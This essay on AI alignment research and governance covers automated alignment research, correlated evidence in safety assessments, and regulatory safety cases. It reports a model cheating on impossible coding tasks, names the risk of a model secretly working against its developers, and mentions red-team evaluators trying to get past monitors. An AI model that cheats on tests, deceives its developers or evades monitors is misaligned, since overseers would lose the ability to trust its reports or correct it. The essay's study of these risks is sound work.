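Alignment researchers may have little time, but AI agents might let them get much more done in it. Agents are already good at some of this work. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a weak model can train a stronger one, just as people may someday have to train systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the right answers gets 80%. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. In 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that AI agents beat human experts at finding ways to raise this kind of score.

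Unlike that task, much of alignment research has no number to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They point out that somebody has to judge a powerful system's safety from indirect evidence, and that people are often bad at such judgements. If agents are trained to win human approval, their mistakes will mostly be ones that people fail to notice. Later work would expose such errors in other sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one might be a catastrophe.

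Their second argument is about combining results. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers. Agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dishonest falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the results aren't evidence either way if it is wrong, the chance falls only to about 9%. Another hundred papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share an assumption without anyone noticing.

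Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors. They give plausible reasons why agents' errors would be harder to catch, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss them. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. They do propose ways to find out. One team could hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them, or agents could continue a finished research project whose results came out too late to be in their training data.

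In the meantime, agents could do the parts of the work that people can easily check. METR found that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they are much weaker at strategic judgement. Most replication work is easy to verify. If agents repeated every new alignment experiment on ten other models within a week, researchers would learn which results apply to more than one model. People would still have to decide what the results meant for more capable systems.

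### Acting without agreement

Governments and companies will have to make some decisions before researchers agree, but people who disagree about the risk may disagree less about what to do. In the 2023 project, the median worried participant saw a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, such as extinction or widespread misery, and the median sceptic saw 30%. The two groups disagreed mainly about when such an outcome might happen. One sceptic thought that 1% and 25% chances of most people dying were both "too damn high", so they called for the same response.

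People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can also agree on a precaution if its downsides are small enough. Suppose A puts the risk at 25% and B puts it at 1%. A precaution that halves the risk would lower it by 12.5 percentage points on A's estimate and by half a point on B's. If they value everything else alike, both should support the precaution as long as its downsides are less than 0.5% as bad as a catastrophe. They will still disagree if the downsides are between 0.5% and 12.5% as bad, which might be the case for a long pause in AI development. It makes sense to adopt the precautions with small downsides first, without waiting for agreement on the rest.

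The two camps could agree on a rule for decisions about a particular system before they know the result. British regulators require operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to make a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its intended use. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the installation is dangerous. A similar rule for AI could suit both camps, because optimists expect most systems to pass and pessimists expect the dangerous ones to fail.

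Such a rule would need to be specific. For example, a company might have to show that blind auditors had found at least nine out of ten flaws planted by outsiders, and that an embedded evaluator had failed to get past the company's monitors. Optimists and pessimists would disagree about the right number, but they could bargain over that more easily than over the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case can fail in the way Bowkis and colleagues describe if most of its evidence depends on one assumption that proves false. Regulators could require the company to list every assumption that several of its arguments share and to say what result would disprove each one. Companies will also learn to pass whatever test the rule contains, so regulators would have to revise the test on a fixed schedule, as governments did with the limits in the Montreal Protocol. Someone other than the company has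 to enforce the rule, because a company that writes its own rule can rewrite it when a model fails.
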